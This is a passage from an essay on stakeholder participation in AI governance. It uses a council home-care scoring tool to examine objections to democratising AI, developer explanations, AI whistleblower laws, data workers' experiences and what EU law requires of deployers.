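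The intrinsic and instrumental reasons support different roles. Self-determination is a good reason to give the resident and her daughter a say, and perhaps the caseworker, whose working day the tool organises. It is no reason to strengthen the regulator, who needs records and powers only to help find and correct errors. The intrinsic reasons also provide no particular support for giving the senior officer more time per file. Anyone who accepts only the instrumental reasons, however, should be willing to drop the residents' role if it finds no errors.

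Lawyers add reasons of both kinds. Kaminski's *Voices In, Voices Out* considers reasons for involving affected people, from democratic accountability to regulatory design. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) develops these into five: democratic participation, racial justice and non-discrimination, the growing recognition that privacy harms fall on groups as well as individuals, the example of participatory design, and regulatory design. The point about groups matters for home care. If the form disadvantages everyone with a grown-up daughter in town, a law that gives each resident a right over her own file does not fully address the harm to the group.

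Another, more practical reason comes from how regulation is designed. Kaminski and Malgieri describe a trend towards risk regulation, in which regulators write vague duties and leave organisations to work out the details. Under such rules the council largely judges its own conduct, so it helps to involve somebody whose hours are at stake. But this trend also explains why legal provisions for participation are often weak. Campaigners and risk managers both ask for "stakeholder participation", but campaigners want communities to be able to refuse a system, while risk managers want early warning of trouble. The resulting laws tend to encourage consultation without requiring much, and to treat it as a way of managing a system that will go ahead anyway.

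Kaminski concludes that none of the laws she examined adequately considers how to give affected people transparency they can use and the expertise to use it. Sixty pages of technical documentation, for example, would not help the residents much unless someone paid an expert to read it for them.

### Himmelreich's objection

The philosopher Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the idea that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. His main argument starts from cost. Public participation takes money and time, and it may produce worse decisions than experts would. A demand for it therefore needs a justification, and he considers three conditions that could supply one:

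- **Coercion.** An institution that forces people to do things, as a state does when it collects taxes, owes them a say.
- **Pervasive impact.** So does one that shapes people's lives from end to end.
- **Cooperation.** So does one that draws people into a joint scheme, whose benefits and burdens they then have to share out.

Himmelreich argues that AI meets none of these conditions. It coerces only in areas that were already coercive, such as the courts. The pervasive effects come from the social structures in which people use AI. And AI neither creates nor extends schemes of cooperation.

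He has four further objections to democratising AI. It would duplicate existing institutions. It would use resources in ways that lead to injustice, because the most marginalised people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part (quoted by Wielinga and Buijsman). It would be morally short-sighted, because public participation creates its own oversights and moral problems. And it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that worry its supporters. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already make and carry out public decisions.

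This objection is serious in the case of home care. The council rationed care long before it bought the tool, and a caseworker with a paper form could have cut the same five hours. Residents already have councillors to vote for and a panel to appeal to, and it is not obvious why the council's purchase of software should entitle them to more. A residents' assembly on the tool would also tend to attract healthy, retired people with free afternoons, while the daughter was at work or giving care.

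Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is expensive but reject Himmelreich's claims about coercion and impact. They argue that AI coerces in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it so heavily that people in modern societies cannot opt out. As for impact, they think nobody can separate a system's effects from those of the society around it. For example, the definition of fairness that developers choose affects particular groups wherever people use the system.

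Their reply on coercion uses the word too broadly. People cannot opt out of the electricity grid or accounting standards either, and few would conclude that the public should help to design them. The reply on impact is better, but it can also support Himmelreich's recommendation to improve the institutions that use these tools. If a tool is so hard to separate from the institution that uses it, improving the institution may work as well as opening up the tool's design.

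Wielinga and Buijsman argue that some AI systems pass Himmelreich's own tests, and that passing any one is enough. Search engines and social networks could not exist without their algorithms, so it makes little sense to attribute their pervasive impact to an older institution. This argument succeeds. They also point to systems that governments use to check benefit claims or detect fraud, which are plainly coercive. Himmelreich can answer that he has already allowed for these, because benefits offices were coercive before they used computers and existing institutions oversee them. But Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities which found that civil servants often introduced such systems at their own discretion, without a policy choice by the government. In those cases, the existing institutions may never have considered the system.

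So for public services, the reply depends on whether elected bodies actually made the decision. If the councillors debated the question about relatives and voted for it, Himmelreich's point about duplication is strong. If the question came with the software and no councillor read the form, residents have lost a say they are supposed to have through their vote. Neither reply directly addresses his claim about cooperation.

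Himmelreich's objection also has a narrower target than step 5. He opposes broadening and deepening public participation, but he could support a letter that tells the resident about the tool, an appeals panel that has to answer her, a realistic workload for the senior officer and protection for the engineer, since these all improve administration. His argument is a good reason not to assume that each role's "capacity" must be a vote or a direct part in making decisions. It does little to weaken the claim that each role should be able to find out what is happening and demand an answer. *Power to the People?* (2022), which is broadly sympathetic to participation, similarly argues that it has limits and that democratic institutions and laws are better placed to settle some questions of value.

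On cost, *The urban right to AI* (2026) replies that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure. It proposes scaling the effort to the risk and comparing the expense with the cost of a harmful system, including lost trust and the work of putting things right. The comparison is fair in principle but hard to make because, as *Power to the People?* concedes, the benefits of participation are difficult to measure and attribute. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying people who take part, which would help the daughter, and finding other ways to represent those too ill to do so, which the resident may need. Neither suggestion makes participation cheaper. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but it also accepts that democratisation may have drawbacks.

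### Expertise, responsibility and who counts

Critics also object that lay people know too little about AI to make good decisions about it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) replies that many decisions about AI, such as what data to collect and what goal to set, depend heavily on values, and that democratic processes can include teaching and expert advice. *The urban right to AI* proposes that residents control the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts set the technical parameters within those limits.

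This is a good answer to the question about relatives. Whether a woman should get less help because her daughter lives nearby is a moral and political question, and a statistician has no special authority on it. But values and technique are not always so easy to separate. The company may have to choose between a scoring method that makes fewer mistakes overall and one that spreads its mistakes more evenly. That is a choice about fairness, but residents can't make it until somebody explains it to them. If only the company explains it, the company still has a good deal of control over what they decide. Independent help costs money, and Issues in Science and Technology reports that research projects very often ask civil society groups to do unpaid work before they can take part.

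Another objection is that involving more people dilutes responsibility. If a residents' panel has looked at the tool, the council can say that the residents approved it. This adds to what Bovens described as the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The danger is real, but it exists before residents are involved. Kuehnert and colleagues observe that organisations often define and assign responsibilities for AI ambiguously, which confuses even the staff.

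The best reply is that the power to question a decision is separate from the duty to answer for it. When the daughter demands reasons, she takes no responsibility for the nine hours, and the council has to be more specific about who does. Kaminski and Malgieri similarly treat participation as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, and say it has to work alongside other forms of accountability. The reply is weaker once people share the decision itself. If the form can change only with the consent of both the council and an elected residents' group, each can blame the other when a bad question stays on it. Such an arrangement needs a written rule about who answers to a resident who loses hours, and the council is the obvious candidate because it has the legal duty and the budget.

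The last objection is that if everyone is affected, the word "stakeholder" doesn't single anyone out. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, because a group can't decide anything democratically until somebody decides who belongs to it. One common answer is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects. For the home-care tool, that means the residents and their families, the care workers whose shifts disappear, the hospital that admits a resident after a fall, and every local taxpayer. A narrower answer includes only people whom the decision binds, which covers the resident but not her daughter, since the decision doesn't require the daughter to do anything.

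Under either answer, different people can have different powers. The resident has the strongest claim, because the decision is about her and she cannot go elsewhere, so she should be able to demand reasons and a review. The daughter has a claim to give evidence and to complain on her own account, because the council's decision relies on her unpaid work. A taxpayer who thinks the tool is a waste of money can write to her councillor. Kaminski and Malgieri propose thinking of affected people as rights-holders who could challenge systems individually or collectively. This helps limit who has these powers, because a right has to belong to particular people, but someone still has to decide who those people are.

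This works for home care because the council has a list of the people it assesses. Maas and Moreno Inglés note that empowering stakeholders becomes more demanding as a system's reach grows, from a tool in one area of medicine to a public service and then to a global product such as ChatGPT. No one could list everyone affected by a general-purpose chatbot. People can still challenge a particular use of it, such as an employer's decision to screen applications with it, because that use has a deployer and a set of applicants. The objection largely succeeds for the design of the chatbot itself, and most people will have to rely on regulators and elected governments to act for them.

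## Developers, data workers and outsiders invited into design

A fault in an AI system is usually easiest to fix before release. While the home-care assessment form is still a draft, the software company can rewrite the question about relatives in an afternoon. Once forty caseworkers use the form and the council has planned its budget around the scores, the same change may take months. The people who could speak up before release are developers, the data workers who label the system's data or moderate content, and any outsiders the company invites to take part in the design.

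### Developers struggle to explain their own systems

Developers know more about a system's workings than anyone else, so lawmakers may assume that developers can explain it to other people if a rule requires it. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 194 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had some experience as data scientists from jobs, internships or research. Each student spent about eight hours on explanations for an imaginary low-cost device that photographs the eye to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They had to produce general information about the device, such as a handbook for nurses, and an explanation of one patient's result.

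In the first experiment, 124 students received a policy as guidance. Some got a single sentence asking for clear and accessible documentation in plain language, and others also got a detailed list of requirements. Some versions of the policy gave a purpose, such as preserving people's dignity. These differences had little effect on what the students wrote. In the second experiment, all 70 students received the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it.

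Grading made the students comply with the policy more often, and more of them described the device's limitations, for example. But only 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm, and only 20% said which personal data the device had used. Most explanations were unsuitable for nurses and patients, whether or not the policy affected grades. The researchers judged that 88% required knowledge of machine learning. In the first experiment, almost all the explanations for patients highlighted parts of the eye image, often without saying what the highlighting meant. Across both experiments, only four explanations for patients met the policy's standard for plain language, the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old.

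The students' comments suggest why. They complained about having to write simply, but rarely wondered what a patient would want to know. Clinicians the researchers had consulted wanted much less than most students provided: the result, the personal data behind it, what to do next and whom to contact. A few students came close to this. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described what it could do to their sight and urged them to see a specialist.

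The students had no access to nurses or patients, and their training on explanations consisted of 160 minutes of lectures, two readings and a lab session, so the experiment is better evidence about developers without specialist help than about an experienced medical-device company. The researchers judged the explanations themselves rather than testing them on patients. Still, the home-care company's engineers are probably in a similar position to the students. If a law only required them to explain the tool to residents, they might write an accurate page about "feature importance" that residents could not use. Nahar and colleagues recommend training, more concrete guidance and testing explanations on the people who will read them.

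### Safe ways for insiders to object

The engineer who found the fault in the question about relatives understands it without help, but she needs someone other than her manager to report it to. An internal escalation route would help her only if the person receiving her report had the authority to delay a release and a duty to reply. Otherwise, the company would mostly learn which employees are unhappy. One practitioner interviewed for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group, but the managers' response concerned only the company's reputation.

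If the internal route fails, an employee may want to warn a regulator or the public. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the lack of whistleblower protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws cover people who report lawbreaking, but the risks that worried these employees were not yet illegal.

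Lawmakers have responded in different ways. This table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage AI risks | Catastrophic risks and violations of the law | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Article 87 of the EU AI Act | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | In application since 2 August 2026 |
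| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law on AI, and failures to respond to specific dangers | Bill before Congress |

SB 53 has taken effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest and most capable models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), these companies may not adopt or enforce a contract that prevents employees from disclosing catastrophic risks. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals such a risk, even if no law has been broken. They can report it to California's attorney general, federal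 authorities or someone with authority over them at work. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* adds that large developers must maintain anonymous reporting channels. These developers must also send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

Article 87 applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. A worker can also go directly to a public authority. If her employer then dismisses her, it has to prove that it had a legitimate reason, which helps because employees can rarely prove why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within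 weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gives another reason, which she denies.

The US bill dates from 15 May 2025 and has sponsors from both parties. Its remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employees could not sign these rights away, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that its main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in late September, and that it was still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold both chambers of the new Congress, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

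Congress could also weaken existing protection. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports on a package of federal bills that, according to the office of one of the lawmakers who wrote it, would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. It is unclear whether this would affect SB 53's protections for employees.

None of these laws clearly protects the home-care engineer. SB 53 would not help her, because her company does not train frontier models and an unfair question on a form is not a catastrophic risk. The US bill might help, but only if the fault broke a federal law or amounted to a specific danger to the public. Article 87 covers her kind of employer, but she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached the AI Act or was about to. EU lawmakers have postponed the most relevant duties, which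 are those for high-risk systems. For now, much depends on whether the company has a working escalation route.

### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

Companies find it harder to ignore an objection from several thousand employees than from one. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons.

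Employees failed to get a similar result over Project Nimbus, a contract of about $1.2 billion for Google and Amazon to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Workers at both companies published an open letter against it in 2021, and in April 2024 some staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google dismissed about 50 people, saying they had disrupted work, and kept the contract. Israeli officials had said in 2021 that it barred the companies from shutting off services because of a boycott or from refusing them to particular government bodies.

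The contracts help explain the different outcomes. Google could satisfy the Maven protesters by letting an agreement expire, but it would have had to break one to satisfy the Nimbus protesters. Two disputes at one company are too few to establish how much the contracts mattered, however. Nimbus was also worth far more money, and managers can more easily justify firing people for a sit-in than for a letter.

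The employees' success over Maven was also limited. Google finished its work under the contract, and the Defense Department continued the programme with other companies. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons from its principles. Managers could withdraw the promise that employees had won, which is an example of the insecurity described in the non-domination argument.

This kind of objection is therefore best made before anyone signs the contract. Suppose the contract commits the council to the tool for five years, with no right to suspend it. Even if the engineer and the caseworkers persuaded every manager that the question about relatives is unfair, the council would still have to pay for the tool. A clause allowing suspension after a serious fault would make their objections more useful, though the company might charge more for it.

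### Data workers

Ajmani and colleagues give some first-hand accounts from data workers, who often know little about the systems they help to build. They interviewed three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They call all of these people secondary stakeholders because they influence AI systems without a direct contract with one. In their view, meaningful participation has three levels, informedness, consent and agency, and each depends on the one before. Informedness means having enough information to decide whether to take part, consent means being able to agree or refuse without coercion, and agency means being able to shape the results.

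Fiona (all the names are pseudonyms) worked as a paid content moderator and did not realise that her work was training an AI system. The company had told her the job might be slightly challenging, but she ended up watching gruesome videos of the war in her home country. She described nightmares, insomnia and suicidal thoughts among the moderators. Katie labelled data on an online marketplace for small tasks. She stopped when one task involved tagging photographs of border crossings, because she realised someone might use her work for a purpose she opposed. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew that companies were training language models on her online community's posts, but she could only accept this or leave.

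Ajmani and colleagues draw three archetypes from the interviews. The reluctant data contributor would withdraw her data if she knew how companies were using it and had a real choice. The unsupported activist pushes for better conditions with little help from researchers or designers, often after a bad experience of her own. The well-intentioned practitioner is a researcher or developer who tries to inform and involve people but cannot do so for everyone whose data goes into a large system.

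The interviews show how these problems arise but not how common they are, because only 12 people took part, some of them recruited through activist mailing lists and researchers' online groups. The three levels may also be less orderly than the theory suggests. Katie could always refuse a task, but for a long time she did not know she had a reason to. Sabrina had the information but no acceptable way to refuse. A company that wants to treat data workers better has to work on all three levels at once.

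One interviewee, Falen, had a better experience. She is a mental-health expert who labels therapy sessions for an AI company, and she can get a different session if one is too distressing. The company gives up little by allowing this, although a specialist may obtain this right more readily than a worker who could easily be replaced. The right also covers only her own workload. To challenge the system itself, she would need to know its purpose and have someone to tell if the labels were producing bad results.

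Whistleblower laws offer data workers uneven protection. SB 53 covers only certain employees of frontier developers, which excludes contractors' staff. The EU directive includes them, but a moderator elsewhere in the world may struggle to rely on it. Distressing work is also not in itself a breach of the AI Act. Collective action may be more realistic. Fiona set up a support group for former moderators and campaigns for regulation to protect future ones. But Katie pointed out that advocacy takes a lot of time and energy, and data workers usually have to do it unpaid.

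### Whom companies invite, and what they let them discuss

Guidance on responsible AI often recommends involving outsiders to give them more power. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* analyses 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, 26 of which recommend involvement to rebalance power over decisions. It compares this guidance with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. Only 11% of the practitioners said they involved stakeholders to give agency to the people a system affects. The most common reason was to understand stakeholders' needs (58%), and 48% wanted to make the system easier to use.

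This shaped whom the practitioners involved. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. The development team, senior executives and lawyers usually decided who took part.

Companies also tended to involve people late. The usual methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which normally happen after the company has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with its users or the people it would affect. In the home-care example, the company might ask the daughter whether the form is easy to read, but not whether having a daughter nearby should count against a resident.

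Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders might conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven mentioned conflicts with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had felt pressure to get the answers that managers wanted. These findings rely on practitioners' accounts of their own work, and 99 of the 130 practitioners came from a website that pays people to take part in research. The interviewees were volunteers, most of whom wanted to involve stakeholders more, so companies without such employees may involve them even less.

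Research projects follow similar practices, even though they face less commercial pressure. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved participants. Researchers usually decided whom to approach, and they mostly recruited the system's users or people who created its data. Some left out patients when designing a tool for healthcare workers because patients were harder to involve.

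*From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) reports interviews with 18 organisers of such projects. They relied heavily on groups they already knew and found it hard to recruit people whom a system would affect only indirectly, some of whom were not interested. A resident who has never heard of the home-care tool has little reason to spend an afternoon discussing it. The company would first have to explain how the tool might affect her hours, which it may prefer not to do.

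Even a well-chosen group of participants can have very little to decide. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) analysed 56 publications about participatory projects and interviewed 12 of the people who wrote them. The interviewees said the organisations behind the projects largely determined what participants could discuss. In some public-sector projects, legislation already required the use of an AI tool to assess risk, so participants could discuss how to use it but not whether to. Within these limits, the people in charge of a project usually decided who counted as a stakeholder, how participants would interact and whether they had to reach agreement.

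Project leaders also used substitutes for the people concerned. One project asked teachers to imagine that they were children. In another, a participant trained a machine-learning model of her preferences, which would vote for her on how to share resources. The model would keep voting for an unspecified time, even if she changed her mind.

One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees thought full participation was absurd, because participants would have to come to the office every day and help with every decision. This is a fair objection to involving everyone in everything, but a few decisions matter much more than the rest. The daughter does not need to help choose a database, but she could make a difference in a two-hour meeting about which facts should raise or lower a resident's hours, provided the company has not already decided.

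### Participation for show

"Participation-washing" happens when an organisation takes credit for involving people without giving them a real chance to affect the result. The home-care company might hold a pleasant workshop with eight residents, put their photographs in its brochure and release the form unchanged, wasting the residents' afternoon.

This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. A designer may listen carefully to the residents and then find that her manager has already promised the council a release date. Participation with a narrow purpose can be sincere. If the company says openly that it only wants help with the wording of a letter, residents can decide whether that is worth their time, and their suggestions may well improve the letter. The problem arises when the company implies that residents can change more than they really can.

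ECNL and SocietyInside's *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025) is a practical guide to avoiding this. ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, and the organisation SocietyInside developed it with more than 300 individuals and groups. It has three elements:

- **Shared purpose:** the organisation involves people for reasons that go beyond its own interests.
- **Trustworthy process:** it is open about what cannot change, makes taking part practical, and pays people for their time where appropriate.
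- **Visible impact:** the participants' contribution affects a decision, and the organisation explains where other priorities prevailed.

ECNL tried the framework in 2023 and 2024 with the social media platform Discord, which was building models to detect abuse and harassment, and with the City of Amsterdam, which was developing bicycles that scan public spaces with image recognition. At Discord, ECNL worked directly with engineers and influenced several products at an early stage. Starting early also meant having less to show people, because Discord had not yet decided what to build. ECNL is judging its own framework, so these reports are better evidence that companies can use it than that it gives affected people more power.

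The main practical objection is that the framework is voluntary. ECNL attributes much of the success at Discord to support from the chief legal officer and a senior policy director. A company without such people can decline to use the framework, or use only the least demanding parts. Companies that already wanted to listen are probably the most likely to adopt it.

### Proposals to make participation binding

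Maas and Moreno Inglés propose taking some of these choices away from developers by legally requiring an independent person or body, trained in stakeholder inclusion, to take part in the design process. This party would suggest which stakeholders to include and how many, and check that developers consider their views. For the home-care tool, it could insist that the company talk to relatives who provide care as well as to caseworkers.

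This would be more reliable than a manager's goodwill, but someone has to pay for it. If the company chooses and pays the independent party, that party has a reason to demand little. If a public body does, it needs money and enough trained people, and small developers may have to wait for a trained person to become available. Maas and Moreno Inglés also suggest that the same party could support the developers and check how they used the input, but it would then partly be checking its own work. Separate people could do the two jobs, but that would cost more.

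They also propose that developers disclose what they discussed with stakeholders, what input they received and how they used it. The company would have to write, for example, that four relatives objected to the question about living nearby and that it kept the question because past records supported it. The daughter, a journalist or the council could then ask whether that was a good reason. Without such a record, they might not know that anyone had objected.

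Disclosure also has drawbacks. Companies may say that it would reveal trade secrets, and participants may speak less freely if their employer or council could recognise them. A summary without names would solve part of this problem. It is harder to stop a company from writing a document that claims it carefully considered every suggestion, even if it did not. Somebody independent would have to compare the document with notes of the meetings.

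Maas and Moreno Inglés also want participants to be able to contest how developers used their input. The company would then have to answer their suggestions. But participants will often disagree, which makes it hard to decide what effect an objection should have. If any objection could delay a release, one determined person could hold up a tool that most residents wanted, but if objections had no effect on the release, the right to contest would be little better than a comments box. As a compromise, an independent reviewer could require a reply to every objection and delay a release only over serious ones. The right would still not help relatives whom nobody invited.

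*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes shared control at every stage of a system's life, including community vetoes, based on four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. A veto would give residents real power over the form, but someone would first have to decide who can use it on behalf of everyone who receives care. One workshop participant said that monthly meetings would be possible only if the budget paid for childcare and travel. For the daughter, the equivalent would be a paid carer to sit with her mother.

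Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that the law cannot specify in advance exactly how many people to involve or which groups they should come from, since even two hospitals in the same country may work differently. They think an independent party could judge this case by case. That seems reasonable, although developers would then find it harder to predict what the law requires.

### Cooperative and public ownership

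Another way to give people power over a system is to let them own it. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that developers' power comes partly from owning the computers, data and other resources that AI requires, and that rules on participation don't change who owns them. They discuss platform cooperatives, in which workers or several groups of stakeholders own a digital service together. They also mention James Muldoon's proposal for "platform socialism", in which people would control digital assets at the most local level possible through cooperatives, data trusts and other organisations.

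Cost is the obvious objection. A cooperative could probably afford to build a scoring tool for home care, but training a frontier model takes far more computing power than most could buy. Maas and Moreno Inglés admit that it is also hard to say where an AI system begins and ends. A cooperative that owned the tool might still rent its computers from one large company and license a language model from another.

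Cooperative ownership also gives power to members, who may not be the people the system affects. A cooperative of caseworkers might design a form that is quick to fill in but unfair to residents with daughters. Residents and relatives would need their own membership and votes, and enough time to use them.

Public ownership has a similar weakness. If the council owned the tool, it could inspect the scoring and change the question about relatives without asking a supplier. But the council also has to stay within its care budget, so it might want to keep the question as much as the company does. Residents would still depend on elections, reviews and complaints to make the council listen.

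### How little EU law requires

EU lawmakers have adopted almost none of these ideas. As Maas and Moreno Inglés point out, recital 65 of the AI Act says only that a provider choosing measures to manage risks should, "when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders". Recital 96 says that deployers assessing a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights "could involve relevant stakeholders", where appropriate, to collect information. Both let the organisation decide whether involvement is relevant or appropriate. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

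Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out the assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The same duty applies to organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and what specific harm it might do them. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results.

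The article does not require the deployer to speak to anyone in the groups it lists. The council could name "older residents and their families" as an affected group, describe the risk that some of them will lose care, and send off the form without meeting any of them. The assessment would still have some value, because the council would have to put the risk in writing and the regulator could later ask what the council did about it. A stronger rule could require the council to say whom it consulted, or explain why it consulted nobody. This would avoid fixing the number of participants in advance, though a council could still give a weak explanation.

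The council does not have to carry out the assessment yet, because the 2026 amendment postponed Article 27 along with other duties. When the duty applies, it will fall on the council rather than the software company, which will normally have finished the tool by then. Residents who took part could influence whether the council uses the tool and under what rules, but they could change the question about relatives only if the council was willing to raise it with the company.

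## Deploying organisations and the people who work with AI

The council has to justify the hours it gives each resident, but the software company decided how the tool works out the score. A caseworker who doubts a score therefore needs her managers to let her question it, and needs the company to tell them enough to find out whether she is right.

### What a deployer needs from its supplier

To question the company, the council needs documentation of what the tool is for, what data the company used to build it and how much each answer on the form counts. It especially needs to know the tool's limits, for example that the company never checked the scores of residents whose relatives have full-time jobs. It also needs logs of the answers a caseworker entered, the resulting score and the version of the tool that produced it. Without logs, nobody at the council can work out why a resident lost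 five hours last spring.

The contract determines what the council can do with this information. A good contract would let the council, or an independent expert, audit the tool. It would require the company to announce changes in advance and to correct serious faults by a deadline. It would also let the council stop using the tool after a serious fault without paying for the remaining years, and take its records in a format another supplier could read.

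The AI Act will help deployers get this information. *Article 13*, published by the European Commission, requires developers to supply high-risk systems with instructions that deployers can understand. The instructions must give the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the developer found in testing and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. They must also describe known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the measures for human oversight. Because of the 2026 postponement, these duties will not apply to stand-alone high-risk systems like the home-care tool until 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports.

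Developers have to provide some of the most useful information only in certain cases. They must describe how well the system performs for specific groups "when appropriate", and explain how to collect and interpret its logs "where relevant". The company could argue that separate performance figures for residents with relatives nearby are not appropriate. Article 13 also gives the council no right to audit the company or to stop paying it, so the council has to negotiate those rights.

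If a council that scores cases with a company's AI tool doesn't keep its own ability to assess them, it becomes more dependent on the company each year. At first, it could go back to paper assessments. After three years, the most experienced assessors have retired, the newer caseworkers have only ever worked with scores, and the old records are in the company's format. The council can no longer credibly threaten to end the contract, and when somebody questions the tool, it has to ask the company whether the company made a mistake.

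A council has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract for an AI tool. A small council may not have much even then, because the company can sell to somebody else. Several councils buying together could insist on the same terms, though they would have to agree on what they wanted and might wait longer for the tool.

### Explanation as teamwork

Good documentation still needs people with the time and knowledge to interpret it. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes how staff at two companies working on predictive maintenance tried to make sense of AI outputs. In predictive maintenance, software analyses sensor data and warns staff that a machine may be about to fail.

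One was a German car manufacturer introducing the software in a division of about 1,500 staff that makes chassis. Herrmann draws on company documents and interviews with four people: a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner. The software initially used rules based on the staff's own experience, and the company was considering machine learning to replace this manual work. In testing, the software produced many false alarms. An operator had to inspect the machine each time, so operators began to collect the warnings and deal with the most urgent first. When a warning proved unfounded, operators and specialists often worked out together what had gone wrong and whether to change the threshold that triggered it.

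The managers considered allowing only a few "key users" to make such changes because they worried that operators would adjust the software to give themselves less maintenance work. The operators replied that key users would be too far from the machines to know what a particular warning meant. Both concerns are reasonable. Herrmann describes a compromise in which the people who work with a machine can try out a change, and a team that includes their supervisors then decides whether to make it permanent.

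The other company makes pumps and monitors them for its customers. Its machine-learning system flags unusual sensor readings. Data analysts work out which combination of data caused the alert, then service technicians, who know the pumps, judge whether it indicates a fault or something rare but harmless. If they understand the cause, they add a rule to the company's older software, which can show staff which rule set off an alarm. This is extra work, but the next technician gets an explanation without calling an analyst.

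Herrmann concludes that explaining an AI output often takes a team. He argues that managers must therefore allow time for it during normal working hours and decide when and for how long staff may look for an explanation. Otherwise, an operator with a queue of warnings has to choose between understanding one and clearing the rest. Staff also need to know that colleagues and supervisors will appreciate it when they challenge the system.

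He also argues that organisations need a human intermediary to pass explanations on to the people affected. At the pump company, what the analysts and technicians find out can help customers understand a problem and decide how to respond. At the council, the intermediary might be a named officer who can read the logs, ask the caseworker what she saw and telephone the daughter. The officer would need enough independence to admit that a score was wrong. An officer whose job is to defend the council's decisions would probably send the daughter a clearer letter but leave the nine hours unchanged.

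These case studies show how staff can look for explanations. Herrmann bases his recommendations for protected time and an intermediary on interviews, group discussions and earlier research, but he did not measure whether either led to better decisions. Not all the managers agreed with him, and some hoped to introduce AI as just another tool with hardly any organisational change. The pump company also had an advantage over the council, because its analysts met weekly with the system's developers, who worked for the same company, whereas the caseworker's questions have to go through a supplier's helpdesk.

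### Psychological safety and the willingness to disagree

Staff who have time to question a tool may still keep quiet because they expect trouble. Psychological safety is a person's belief that she can ask questions, seek help and admit mistakes at work without suffering for it. In *Safety First*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) examined whether psychological safety was associated with AI use among 2,257 employees of one global consulting firm.

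The employees rated 11 statements, such as "I won't receive criticism if I admit to an error or mistake", and the researchers averaged the ratings. They measured adoption with a single yes-or-no question about whether employees used AI tools in their workflow, and 55.7% said yes. Those employees also reported how often they used AI and how long ago they started.

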